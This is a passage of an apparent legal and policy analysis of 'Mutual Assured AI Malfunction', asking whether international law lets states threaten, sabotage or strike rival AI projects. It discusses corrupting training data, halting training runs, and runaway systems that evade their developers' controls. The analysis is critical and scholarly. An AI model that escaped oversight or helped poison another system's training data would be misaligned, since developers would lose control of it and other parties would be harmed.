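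The predicted change would be difficult because the ban on force is unusually well protected. Customary law changes when states generally adopt a new practice and accept it as law, and a treaty can change the rules between its parties. But the International Court of Justice has quoted the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which called the ban a conspicuous example of *jus cogens*. These are the few peremptory rules that states cannot set aside by agreement and that only a new rule of the same rank can replace. Governments do stretch the law of self-defence when they feel threatened, as the Bush administration did in 2002, and reactions to past strikes on weapons programmes give some idea of how much stretching other governments will tolerate. A right to attack AI projects would still need very wide acceptance, including from countries that expected to be attacked under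 it. The Global Times editorial on the CNAS study gives little sign that China would agree.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw an analogy to nuclear deterrence, which they say would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Strategic practice changed enormously after that, but nuclear deterrence, as a threat to respond to an attack, did not need a new legal ground for using force. The legal history of nuclear weapons also suggests that customary law develops slowly when major powers disagree. By 1996, no state had used a nuclear weapon in war for half a century, and the General Assembly had been declaring such use unlawful since 1961. The International Court of Justice still did not find a customary ban, because a number of states adhered strongly to deterrence.

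In the same opinion, the judges could not decide whether nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence "in which the very survival of a State is at stake". This passage is the most useful to Hendrycks and Khoja, because an advocate of MAIM could argue that if the Court hesitated to forbid even nuclear weapons in such a case, it would hardly forbid the sabotage of a data centre. But the Court was considering which weapons a state could use when it already had a right to defend itself, and fear for its survival does not give a state that right.

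### Hostile use and loss of control

International law has to distinguish between a rival that uses superintelligence to dominate others and a rival that loses control of it. Writers on MAIM tend to treat the two as one danger, since either could destroy a neighbour.

If the rival keeps control of its AI and intends to attack, self-defence is the right category, and the dispute is over when the threatened state may use force. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. That explains why Russia would be afraid, but it is not evidence that the United States plans to attack.

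They also think that a rival would give others "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions if it protected its project against sabotage, ignored demands for transparency and carried on through several rounds of escalation. Refusing to talk might be some evidence of such intentions. Fortifying a data centre is much weaker evidence, because a state with peaceful plans would also do that once foreign governments had threatened to destroy its buildings.

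A rival could also dominate without attacking. It might use better AI to outproduce everyone else and set the terms of trade, which would not be an armed attack. If it threatened force, it would breach Article 2(4), and other states could take the matter to the Security Council. They could use force in self-defence only if an armed attack was imminent, and only under the wider reading of Article 51. Hendrycks and Khoja's phrase "total geopolitical power" covers all of these outcomes, but only some could give rise to a right of self-defence.

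The risk that a state will lose control of an AI system is hard to treat as grounds for self-defence, because nobody intends an attack. The state running the project may want a safe system and may be among the first victims if it fails. Lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack requires hostile intent. On one view, a missile fired by mistake could qualify, but that still requires someone to have fired it. A laboratory that may lose control of its system next year has created a risk of an accident, which is closer to a badly run nuclear reactor than to an army at the border. A country downwind of such a reactor may have strong legal complaints, but they do not give it a right to use force against the reactor.

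In the Nicaragua case, the United States accused Nicaragua of violating human rights, and the International Court of Justice replied that force could not be the appropriate way to monitor or ensure respect for them. If a state breached a duty to keep its AI from harming its neighbours, they could seek compensation and demand that it end the breach. A state facing grave and imminent peril can separately plead necessity, even if it has not been attacked. But necessity cannot excuse breaching a peremptory rule, so it cannot excuse the use of force if the ban on force is such a rule.

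If self-defence covered the risk of losing control of an AI system, it could permit attacks between allies. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that even a country's allies would have good reason to worry if it handed AI research over to machines, because a runaway system would threaten them too. If that worry justified force, Japan or France could lawfully bomb an American data centre while knowing that the United States did not intend to use it against them. Few governments would call that self-defence, even if they thought the project reckless.

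The legal position would be different if an uncontrolled AI system were already doing violent damage across borders. The United States and some other governments accept force against an armed group on foreign soil when the local government cannot or will not stop the group, and they might apply the same reasoning to such a system. Many states reject this doctrine, and applying it to software would extend it further. Consent is a firmer legal basis. A government that had lost control of its own system might ask for help, or agree to a foreign strike on its own data centre, because it would be in danger too.

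*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have states agree to accept such action before any emergency. Its Article XII provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence. The parties would agree not to obstruct reasonable action by other parties, which could include narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort after diplomacy had failed. Any force would have to stop once the threat was gone, and each action would be open to review for abuse. The drafters say that a treaty might leave these terms implicit, but that writing them down makes the incentives clearer. The treaty would be new law, and a country that did not join would not have consented to it.

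### Announcing the threat in advance

MAIM relies on threats, which Article 2(4) forbids along with force. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal "for whatever reason", threatening it is illegal too. A government that announced it would bomb any data centre where automated AI research began would therefore break the law by making the announcement, unless it could show that the bombing would be lawful self-defence.

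In an example close to MAIM, the Court said that a state may not threaten force to make another "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". MAIM is meant to close off a technological path, but investing in AI research is also a very large economic decision. Calling the threatened strike "retaliation", as the TIME essay does, would not make it lawful, because the judges noted that armed reprisals in peacetime are considered unlawful.

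Some deterrence is still lawful. The Court described nuclear deterrence as an effort to discourage military aggression by showing that it will serve no purpose. A government could lawfully warn that it would respond to an armed attack carried out with AI, provided its planned response was necessary and proportionate. That warning would be meant to deter an attack, whereas MAIM is meant to deter the building of a system. Merely having the means to sabotage a rival is not necessarily a threat either. The Court accepted that possessing nuclear weapons may suggest a readiness to use them, but thought the legality of possession depended on the use a state had in mind.

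A threat to quietly sabotage a training run may also fall outside Article 2(4), if the sabotage would not itself be force. Other rules, including the one against coercive intervention, would still apply. A government could try to make its version of MAIM comply with the ban on force by threatening only sabotage below that level. But Hendrycks and Khoja want states to show that they are willing to escalate, and the original paper's escalation ladder leads to attacks on data centres and broader hostilities. Publishing a ladder that includes air strikes would make the threat more credible, but also easier to identify as unlawful.

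Vaguer language might reduce the legal risk, because the Court said that whether a stated intention counts as a threat depends on "various factors". Hendrycks and Khoja accept strategic ambiguity as one tool of deterrence, alongside red lines and continuing talks. But a rival that does not know what will provoke an attack may provoke one by accident, so the legally safest wording could still be a poor choice.

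The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons does not bind states, and a great power could announce a policy of MAIM without much fear of a court. The opinion still carries weight because, according to the court, no state, not even those that defended nuclear deterrence, suggested that it would be lawful to threaten force that would be unlawful to use. A government adopting MAIM would have to depart from that position or persuade others that the attack it threatened would be lawful.

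### Data centres as military targets

The law of armed conflict binds both sides in a war, whoever was right to fight. It allows an attack on a data centre only if the centre is a military objective, meaning that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A centre that processes intelligence for an army can qualify, but according to Just Security, a centre does not qualify merely because it once trained a model that the army now uses. The attacker must establish the military use before striking and treat the building as civilian in case of doubt. Iranian state television claimed that Iran had struck the Amazon centres "to identify the role" they played for the enemy, which Iran should have established first. Just Security does not decide whether the strikes were legal, because too little is publicly known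 about the centres' military use, whereas Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call them likely war crimes and consider attacks on data centres generally prohibited. They emphasise that a bomb cannot pick out the military servers in a building that may also support hospitals and water supplies. The United States and Israel, which bombed at least two data centres in Tehran that same week, hold that military use makes the whole building a target and that damage to civilian servers inside it need not count in judging proportionality. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count that damage. A data centre training a superintelligent model that no army yet uses would be a doubtful target on either view, unless the attacker had firm evidence that the centre itself would later serve the enemy's armed forces.

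## Does international law allow sabotage short of force?

International law has no rule against sabotage as such. Whether a state breaks the law by disrupting a rival's AI project without using force depends largely on a dispute over sovereignty. France holds that a state breaks the law as soon as it enters a foreign network without permission, whereas Britain would ask whether the intrusion was coercive. The dispute matters to MAIM because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on "preventive sabotage".

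### When a cyber operation counts as force

In the UN Charter, "force" means armed force. It also covers operations of comparable scale and effects, according to *Use of force* (2021), an entry in the online Cyber Law Toolkit. Lawyers often take this test from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of the law that experts wrote at a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. The manual's Rule 69, as quoted in the Toolkit, compares a cyber operation with non-cyber operations that would count as force. The phrase "scale and effects" comes from the test for an armed attack in the Nicaragua judgment.

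In a statement printed in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), Australia says it would make the comparison by asking whether the attacker intended, or could reasonably have expected, to cause serious or extensive damage, directly or indirectly. That includes injury, death, and objects or critical infrastructure that are destroyed or stop working.

Most disruption of an AI project would fall short of a use of force. When a training run is spoiled, the developer loses time and money, but nobody is hurt and the machines can start again. An agent who sneaked into a laboratory and scrambled its records would do similar harm, and few people would call that military violence. In their Lieber Institute post, Corn and Jensen conclude the same about data poisoning, the corruption of data a model learns from. They think the vast majority of cyber operations,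 even disruptive ones, stay below the threshold. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, crossed it, but Corn and Jensen know of no state that has said so.

Sabotage could still count as force even if it damaged no machines. If a corrupted model ran part of a hospital or a power grid and people died as a result, those deaths would count under Australia's test, provided the saboteur could have foreseen them. Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the Tallinn Manual, has proposed criteria that include how soon the consequences appear, so a long delay would weaken the case for calling the operation force. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace*, he also gives weight to how far the consequences impinge on critical national interests. This criterion is awkward for advocates of MAIM, because a state that shared their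 view of superintelligence could say that wrecking its project had damaged its most critical interest.

### Coercion and matters reserved to the state

An operation below the level of force can still be unlawful intervention, but only if it is coercive and bears on a matter that international law leaves each state free to decide (its *domaine réservé*). A state's economic system is such a matter, and a national plan to lead the world in AI seems to be part of it. A private company's project fits less clearly, though its government could argue that leaving AI to companies was itself a policy choice.

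Coercion is harder to establish. Australia considers an act coercive if it deprives, or is intended to deprive, a state of the ability to control or decide matters of an inherently sovereign nature. Its examples include preventing an election and significantly disrupting a financial system. Sabotaging one company's training run falls far short of either, though the comparison with a financial system would become more plausible if a country's economy came to depend on AI.

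For Corn and Jensen, whether corrupting data is coercive depends on the outcome the saboteur intended. The source of the data and its value at that stage of development also matter. If the United States corrupted Chinese data to dictate what China does, or to deprive it of some protected prerogative, that might be coercion. On this reasoning, an operation that only made Chinese models less accurate would leave China free to pursue whatever AI policy it liked, though with poorer results.

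Corn and Jensen conclude that "carefully crafted precision tools" could impede China's AI development without crossing any legal threshold. They qualify this heavily in the Lieber Institute post. Each operation would need its own assessment, there is little or no state practice on coercive cyber intervention, and some operations against AI data might well be coercive. They say they are not advocating such operations, and they claim only that international law does not rule them out. Their conclusion also concerns operations against data, which are a small part of what a saboteur might do to a data centre.

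MAIM does not fit easily within these limits. Corn and Jensen find it easiest to defend an operation that impedes a rival without dictating its policy, but MAIM uses sabotage, and the threat of it, to make a government give up its bid for superintelligence. A state that published such a threat would give its rival evidence of coercion. It could stay closer to a lawful operation by making no threat and only slowing the rival down, but that would not deter anyone.

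### Is entering the network already a breach?

Corn and Jensen's conclusion is also correct only if no separate rule forbids violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means. Such a rule would matter more in practice than the two already described. According to *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), the vast majority of states' hostile cyber operations fall below the thresholds for force and intervention, and so raise only the issue of sovereignty. Under a sovereignty rule, the victim would also not have to prove coercion, which is the usual explanation of the rule's appeal according to Wheatley's *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning* (2023).

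Governments disagree on whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only a principle from which narrower rules, such as non-intervention, derive. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) groups governments by how much intrusion they would tolerate. France, Austria and the African Union, which speaks for 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access to another state's networks is unlawful. Brazil's 2021 statement, reprinted in the Cyber Law Toolkit, also calls sovereignty a standalone rule. Thailand said in July 2025 that sovereignty applies fully to what states do in cyberspace, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

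The Tallinn Manual, Japan and most Western governments treat sovereignty as a rule that an intruder breaks only by causing physical damage or loss of functionality, or by interfering with inherently governmental functions. The UK Government does not accept that such a rule exists yet, arguing that the general concept of sovereignty is not a clear enough basis for any prohibition beyond non-intervention. The United States has said that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", without committing itself to sovereignty as an independent rule.

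The table applies these positions to four things a state might do to a foreign AI developer. Kurosaki discusses theft and data poisoning himself, and the other entries are inferences from his account.

| Position | Copying a model | Corrupting training data | Halting a training run | Damaging machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Austria, African Union | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Tallinn Manual, Japan | Probably no breach | Disputed, and hard to prove before harm appears | Probably a breach, as loss of functionality | Breach |
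| Britain | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | Breach only if coercive | Breach if coercive, or if it amounts to force |

China has presented itself as a champion of "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, when Xi Jinping said that no state should engage in cyber activities that undermine another's national security. It could therefore easily condemn sabotage of its laboratories. Other governments often accuse both China and Russia of breaking into foreign networks, but Kurosaki does not think this defeats the rule. He reads the Nicaragua judgment to mean that a state that breaks a rule but denies doing so leaves the rule's authority intact, and that only claiming a legal right to act that way would weaken it. By the same logic, covert sabotage of AI projects would do little to make such sabotage lawful, however often states did it. Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that norms will come to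 permit sabotage therefore depends on governments openly defending the practice.

Britain and the United States have had good reason to resist a strict rule, since their own intelligence agencies break into foreign networks, but AI gives them a reason to want one. Britain now describes AI computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets", and an American executive order of June 2026 tells federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems. Yet if a foreign service copied the weights of a British or American laboratory's model (the numbers that make up a trained model), it would cause no damage and compel no change of policy, so the laboratory's government would have no clear basis for calling the theft unlawful. Kurosaki thinks customary law appears to be moving towards the French position, and that AI may speed this up.

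His evidence shows a change of interests more than a change of law. He concedes that domestic legislation does not in itself state what a country accepts as international law, and he does not claim that London or Washington has changed its legal position. Japan relies on the latitude its middle position leaves, because it has authorised measures to enter and neutralise foreign systems as part of its cyber defence. A government that wanted to keep the option of sabotaging foreign AI projects would have a new reason to resist the stricter rule, because the rule would protect Chinese data centres as well as American ones.

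### Countermeasures

An operation that breaches sovereignty or the rule against intervention might still be excused as a countermeasure if the state took it to make another state stop its own breach of international law or repair the harm. The target must already have broken the law. The countermeasure must be proportionate, must not amount to force, and normally requires a warning.

Ordinary AI research breaks no rule of international law. In the Lieber Institute post, Corn and Jensen considered whether China's programme might itself be unlawful intervention, which could have justified countermeasures, and concluded that in most cases it is not. Hostile conduct connected with the research could break a rule. If a rival had stolen a model and built its project on it, a government that shared France's view could treat the theft as a breach and respond proportionately. The United States could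 not easily do the same without first accepting a rule that its own sabotage would ordinarily break.

Countermeasures are also a poor fit for a rival that is about to lose control of its system. The most likely breach would be of a duty to keep activities on its territory from harming other states. In its United Nations statement, Australia describes this duty cautiously, saying that a state should take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and is able to end it. There is no such act until the system harms someone abroad, and by then a government that has lost control may be unable to end it. Countermeasures would make sense only against a government that could still shut the system down but refused.

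### Necessity

Necessity suits this case better than countermeasures because it does not require anyone to have broken the law. Under Article 25 of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, a state may plead necessity only if breaking an obligation is the sole way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity*, the peril may come from private actors, such as companies, for whose conduct no state is responsible. Necessity might also cover harm to bystanders, such as a data centre's customers in other countries, but countermeasures cannot excuse harm to a state that did nothing wrong, as *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* explains.

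The most useful precedent in the commentary by the International Law Commission (2007), which drafted the Articles, is Britain's bombing of the Torrey Canyon. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled large amounts of oil. After other remedies had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It stressed the extreme danger but offered no legal justification, and no government protested. A runaway AI system would resemble the tanker in that nobody intended the harm. But the tanker was already leaking and was not in a foreign country's territory, whereas a rival's data centre is on the rival's territory and may be working normally when it is sabotaged.

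Survival is plainly an essential interest, and the Netherlands would also include services such as electricity, water and banking. The peril is harder to establish. The Commission requires it to be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible", and the state that relies on it is not the sole judge of whether it is. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, about a joint dam project on the Danube that Hungary had abandoned, the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril can be imminent once it is established that its realisation is certain and inevitable. Few specialists could say that loss of control over a system still in training is certain and inevitable.

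The Commission accepts that experts may disagree, and that doubt about the future need not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A government could reasonably argue that a well-documented one in ten chance of catastrophe is a clearly established peril. But the Commission also excludes perils that are merely "contingent", so the government would probably need signs of trouble in the particular system, such as evidence that it had already evaded its developers' controls.

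Sabotage must also be the only way to avert the danger. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient, and cooperation with other states counts as an alternative. If the danger is loss of control, the worried government can tell its rival what it has learned. The rival's leaders may be among the first to suffer, which gives them a reason to listen that they would lack if the danger were their own pursuit of dominance. The saboteur would have to show that it had tried warning its rival or had no time to, and that sabotage would remove the danger rather than briefly delay it.

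A state cannot plead necessity if it substantially contributed to the emergency, and this may be the hardest condition for the great powers to meet. Hungary's plea failed partly on this ground. Merely running an AI programme might not count as a substantial contribution. But if a government's own race for superintelligence, or its threats of sabotage, had driven a rival to skip safety tests, that government would struggle to plead necessity over the resulting danger. A country outside the race would have a stronger plea, but would probably be less able to carry out the sabotage.

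Even a government that met every condition for necessity could use it to excuse only limited disruption. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, and the International Law Commission adds that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate. The Commission thinks the Caroline raid involved necessity, though it is famous as a case of self-defence, but notes that the law on force was very different in 1837. The Commission also has reason to fear abuse of the plea, since the German Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, told the Reichstag in August 1914 that "necessity knows no law".

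Governments that have discussed how the plea of necessity applies in cyberspace are cautious too. Germany would allow active counter-operations in some situations where neither countermeasures nor self-defence is available. France says that measures taken out of necessity remain peaceful, and Sweden expects the plea to succeed only rarely. These governments were mainly considering hostile cyber operations, and using the plea to justify sabotaging another country's research because it looked reckless would extend it considerably.

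### When the saboteur is wrong

If the state's excuse fails, it is responsible for the breach under Article 1 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). It must end the operation, which would presumably include removing any malware it had left behind. It must also make reparation by restoring what it damaged where possible, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology. Authorization under its own law, such as a president's order or a parliament's vote, does not relieve it of these duties.

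A government that had clear evidence of a danger when it acted might still be able to plead necessity if the danger turned out not to exist, but one that acted on suspicion would not. Article 27 leaves open whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must pay for the material loss it caused, and Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded. The International Law Commission explains that, without compensation, a state might shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent state. The excuse also ends when the emergency does, and the state must then comply with its obligations again.

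A victim of sabotage would find it difficult to collect reparation from a great power, because the International Court of Justice may lack jurisdiction and a covert saboteur will probably deny responsibility. But the victim may be able to take countermeasures, which international law allows only in response to a prior breach. A state that unlawfully sabotages a rival's AI project commits such a breach, and so may give the rival a legal ground for disrupting the saboteur's own project. In Australia's view, the victim may decide for itself which state was responsible for an unlawful cyber operation, if it acts reasonably on the facts before it.

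## What would a government have to know before acting?

A government that attacks a rival's AI project bears the burden of proof, and meeting it requires detailed knowledge of a project that the rival has every reason to hide. Under international law, the government must show that the attack is necessary, meaning that the danger is real and nothing milder would avert it. Just-war theory adds two conditions. The attack must be a last resort, meaning that peaceful alternatives have failed or clearly would fail, and it must have a reasonable prospect of success, because an attack that cannot achieve its purpose harms people for nothing. International law has no separate rule about success, but an attack that would not remove the danger can hardly be necessary.

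To apply these conditions to an AI project, a government would have to answer five factual questions. The last two columns of the table are rough judgements of what a foreign intelligence service could learn.

| What the government must show | Condition | What outsiders may see | What probably stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is or will be dangerously capable | Necessity | Chips, data centres, electricity use, released models | New algorithms, unreleased models |
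| The danger point is near | Necessity, last resort | Changes in spending, hiring and computing use | How much of the research AI already does |
| The rival intends to attack | Necessity, in self-defence | Official statements, military contracts | Plans that leaders have not announced or not yet made |
| An attack would stop the project | Prospect of success, necessity | The largest sites | Saved copies, spare sites |
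| The delay would last long enough to matter | Prospect of success, last resort | Chip supply, construction times | How quickly the rival could work around the damage |

If the worry is loss of control, the government must show that the developers will be unable to control their system, rather than establish their intent. The developers themselves may not know that they will be unable to control it.

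Even complete knowledge of a system would not reveal how much harm it could do to a well-defended state. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AGI could give anyone high confidence of destroying a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a first strike. The attacker could never test such a strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks. Fearon concludes that fear of China reaching AGI first is a weaker reason for extreme measures than many people assume. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident, suggesting that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may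 be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on Fearon's argument, but it doesn't strengthen the case for attacking, because ignorance of what a system could do is not evidence that it would be devastating.

### What outsiders can see

MAIM depends on each great power noticing when another approaches superintelligence. Its advocates point to the large data centres that frontier training needs. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), replies that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers used far less infrastructure than their American competitors and partly credited better algorithms.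 Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI project. The US government might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence. American spies might also count the chips correctly but miss the new model design that mattered. Either government could also feed the other false information to make its own project look less advanced.

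Even a good intelligence service would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that one suspicious project in twenty is dangerous, and that the service recognises nine in ten of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags one in ten of the rest. Among 1,000 suspicious projects, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two in three of its warnings would be false.

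Sudden jumps in ability make an AI model even harder for a government to assess. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers have failed to predict how good their own next model will be at specific tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, when developers refine it or connect it to other tools. A foreign agency has to judge the model from fragments of what its developers know.

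These difficulties make it hard to draw a red line, meaning a stated threshold that would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast AI with nuclear war, where a missile launch is unmistakable. A state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify an attack. A line drawn at automated AI research could come too late if that research moves as fast as Abecassis fears. But an earlier line would also catch ordinary progress, since a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects a long series of uneven advances, with no single moment when one country gains total dominance.

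People also disagree about how to define AGI. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought remained, which depended on their definition. Those who expected AGI to give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated AI research is a usable red line, and that a vague deterrent can still work. Nobody has stated exactly what cyberattack on the American power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken the grid down. They note that domestic law also relies on vague words such as "reasonable". They say poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and other verification could reduce it.

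These are fair replies about deterrence, but they do not support a legal claim of necessity. Vagueness can frighten a rival into caution, but a state pleading necessity needs evidence of a particular danger, and its own perception of an imminent threat is not enough. "Reasonable" works in domestic law because courts hear both sides and decide what the word means in each case, which a government planning secret sabotage would not allow.

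Verification would supply better evidence, but Abecassis points out that MAIM's way of obtaining it is circular. A state is supposed to gain access to its rival's project by threatening sabotage, but without access it cannot know when the threat is justified. Threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI might solve this problem, but only by widening the conflict. If the rival agreed to inspections, the worried state would have a peaceful alternative to attacking.

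### Confident and wrong about Iraq

The American and British claims about Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003 are the best-documented warning about acting on such evidence. In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme.

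Much of the nuclear case rested on Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies believed the tubes were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but Energy Department specialists thought they were more likely for rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had interviewed and American analysts could not question. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented both claims to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 and called them "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". The United States and Britain invaded the following month. They based their formal legal case mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions, but the weapons were their chief public justification.

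The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the main judgements in the Estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. In 2005 a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. It concluded that Curveball had invented his story, and it found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' conclusions. Britain's Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and that military action in March 2003 was not a last resort.

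Analysts of a rival's AI could easily repeat two of these mistakes. The first involved the tubes, which had both civilian and military uses, as advanced chips do. Critics of the United States said the same of the Sudanese factory it bombed in 1998. The second was to treat Iraq's evasiveness as a sign of hidden weapons, when Saddam Hussein was evasive partly because he wanted Iran to believe he might still have some. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar inference when they treat a rival's fortifications and secrecy as confirmation of hostile intent.

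In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect the risk of war more than the actual state of the technology does, and that AI companies exaggerate its power to attract investment. A foreign government might therefore mistake a company's advertising for reliable intelligence about its technology.

Better access would not have been enough to prevent the error in Iraq. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Before the 1991 Gulf War, intelligence agencies had underestimated how far Iraq's nuclear work had advanced, and that mistake made analysts reluctant to underestimate Iraq again. Agencies that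 were surprised by DeepSeek could overcorrect in the same way.

### Would an attack stop the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI projects are highly vulnerable. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a country in an AI race would rather spend on research.

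Damaging a project is easier than ending it. A trained model is a file that its developers can copy, so a copy stored elsewhere may survive the destruction of a data centre, as may the people who know how to improve the model. The rival would have less computing power, but it would not have to repeat its research. Wildeford and Delaney say that it could also rebuild, move its training to another site or spread the work across many sites. According to Abecassis, developers who discover that a training run has been corrupted can return to the last uncorrupted version. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

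Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, in which players often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides usually continued, but more slowly, and he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and such games show only what their designers and players consider plausible. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

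An attack that only delays a project can still be useful if the attacker has a use for the time. Delaney considers a delay of at least six months enough to matter. He puts the chance at about 25 per cent that China will feel threatened by American superintelligence, that Chinese attacks will cause such a delay, and that the United States will then back down. He multiplied three rough guesses to get this figure, but it shows why a claim about success has to cover more than the first explosion or malfunction. If the attacker has no plan to use the six months to reach a settlement or build defences, it will face the same danger afterwards and may have to attack again.

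Because sabotage has a limited effect, the threat of it is also a weaker deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in their critique of MAIM that a country that halts its programme under threat loses about as much as one whose programme is attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Abecassis adds that a state hoping for world dominance would accept a delay. A rival might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to deter it.

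Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM need not prevent superintelligence to be useful. Threats tied to automated AI research could push a rival towards less dangerous methods, and even a determined rival would have to spend resources on protection. If talks failed, early sabotage could signal to the rival that it had crossed a line. This is a plausible defence of MAIM as a way of influencing a rival over several years, but it counts against a plea of necessity. Sabotage that uses up a rival's resources or sends it a message does not avert a particular peril, and a state that uses sabotage as its first warning has skipped milder ones. The weakness of a deterrent does not by itself defeat a claim of self-defence, because a state may lawfully repel an attack it failed to deter. The likelihood that the project would survive sabotage is a more serious legal problem.

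### Escalation

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other obsessively and might start a war over an ambiguous sign. Arnold describes how a government that expects an attack because its project looks advanced may decide to attack first. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might decide that it would rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation.

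Hendrycks and Khoja say that these critics blame MAIM for a danger that comes from racing for superintelligence. They expect frightened states to consider sabotage in any case, and think that known escalation ladders, regular talks and verification would make those states less erratic. Their argument is persuasive if the alternative is an unregulated race in which everyone is already preparing to attack, but much less so if MAIM introduces the idea to governments that were not considering it. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing yet sees a decisive moment approaching, and Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States develop the technology first and then apply it better. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, although they think it might take the risk if an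 intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

The risk of escalation bears more on whether a strike would be proportionate and likely to succeed, since a strike that led to nuclear war would protect no one. It does not directly show that a strike is unnecessary, because the original danger may still be real. A government would have to compare the risks of attacking now with the risks of waiting while it tried other means. Showing that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is safer than an uncontrolled race would not settle that comparison.

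### Resilience and last resort

One alternative to pre-emption is to prepare for a rival's success. In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They want American leaders to keep as many options open as possible. Their strategy was inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

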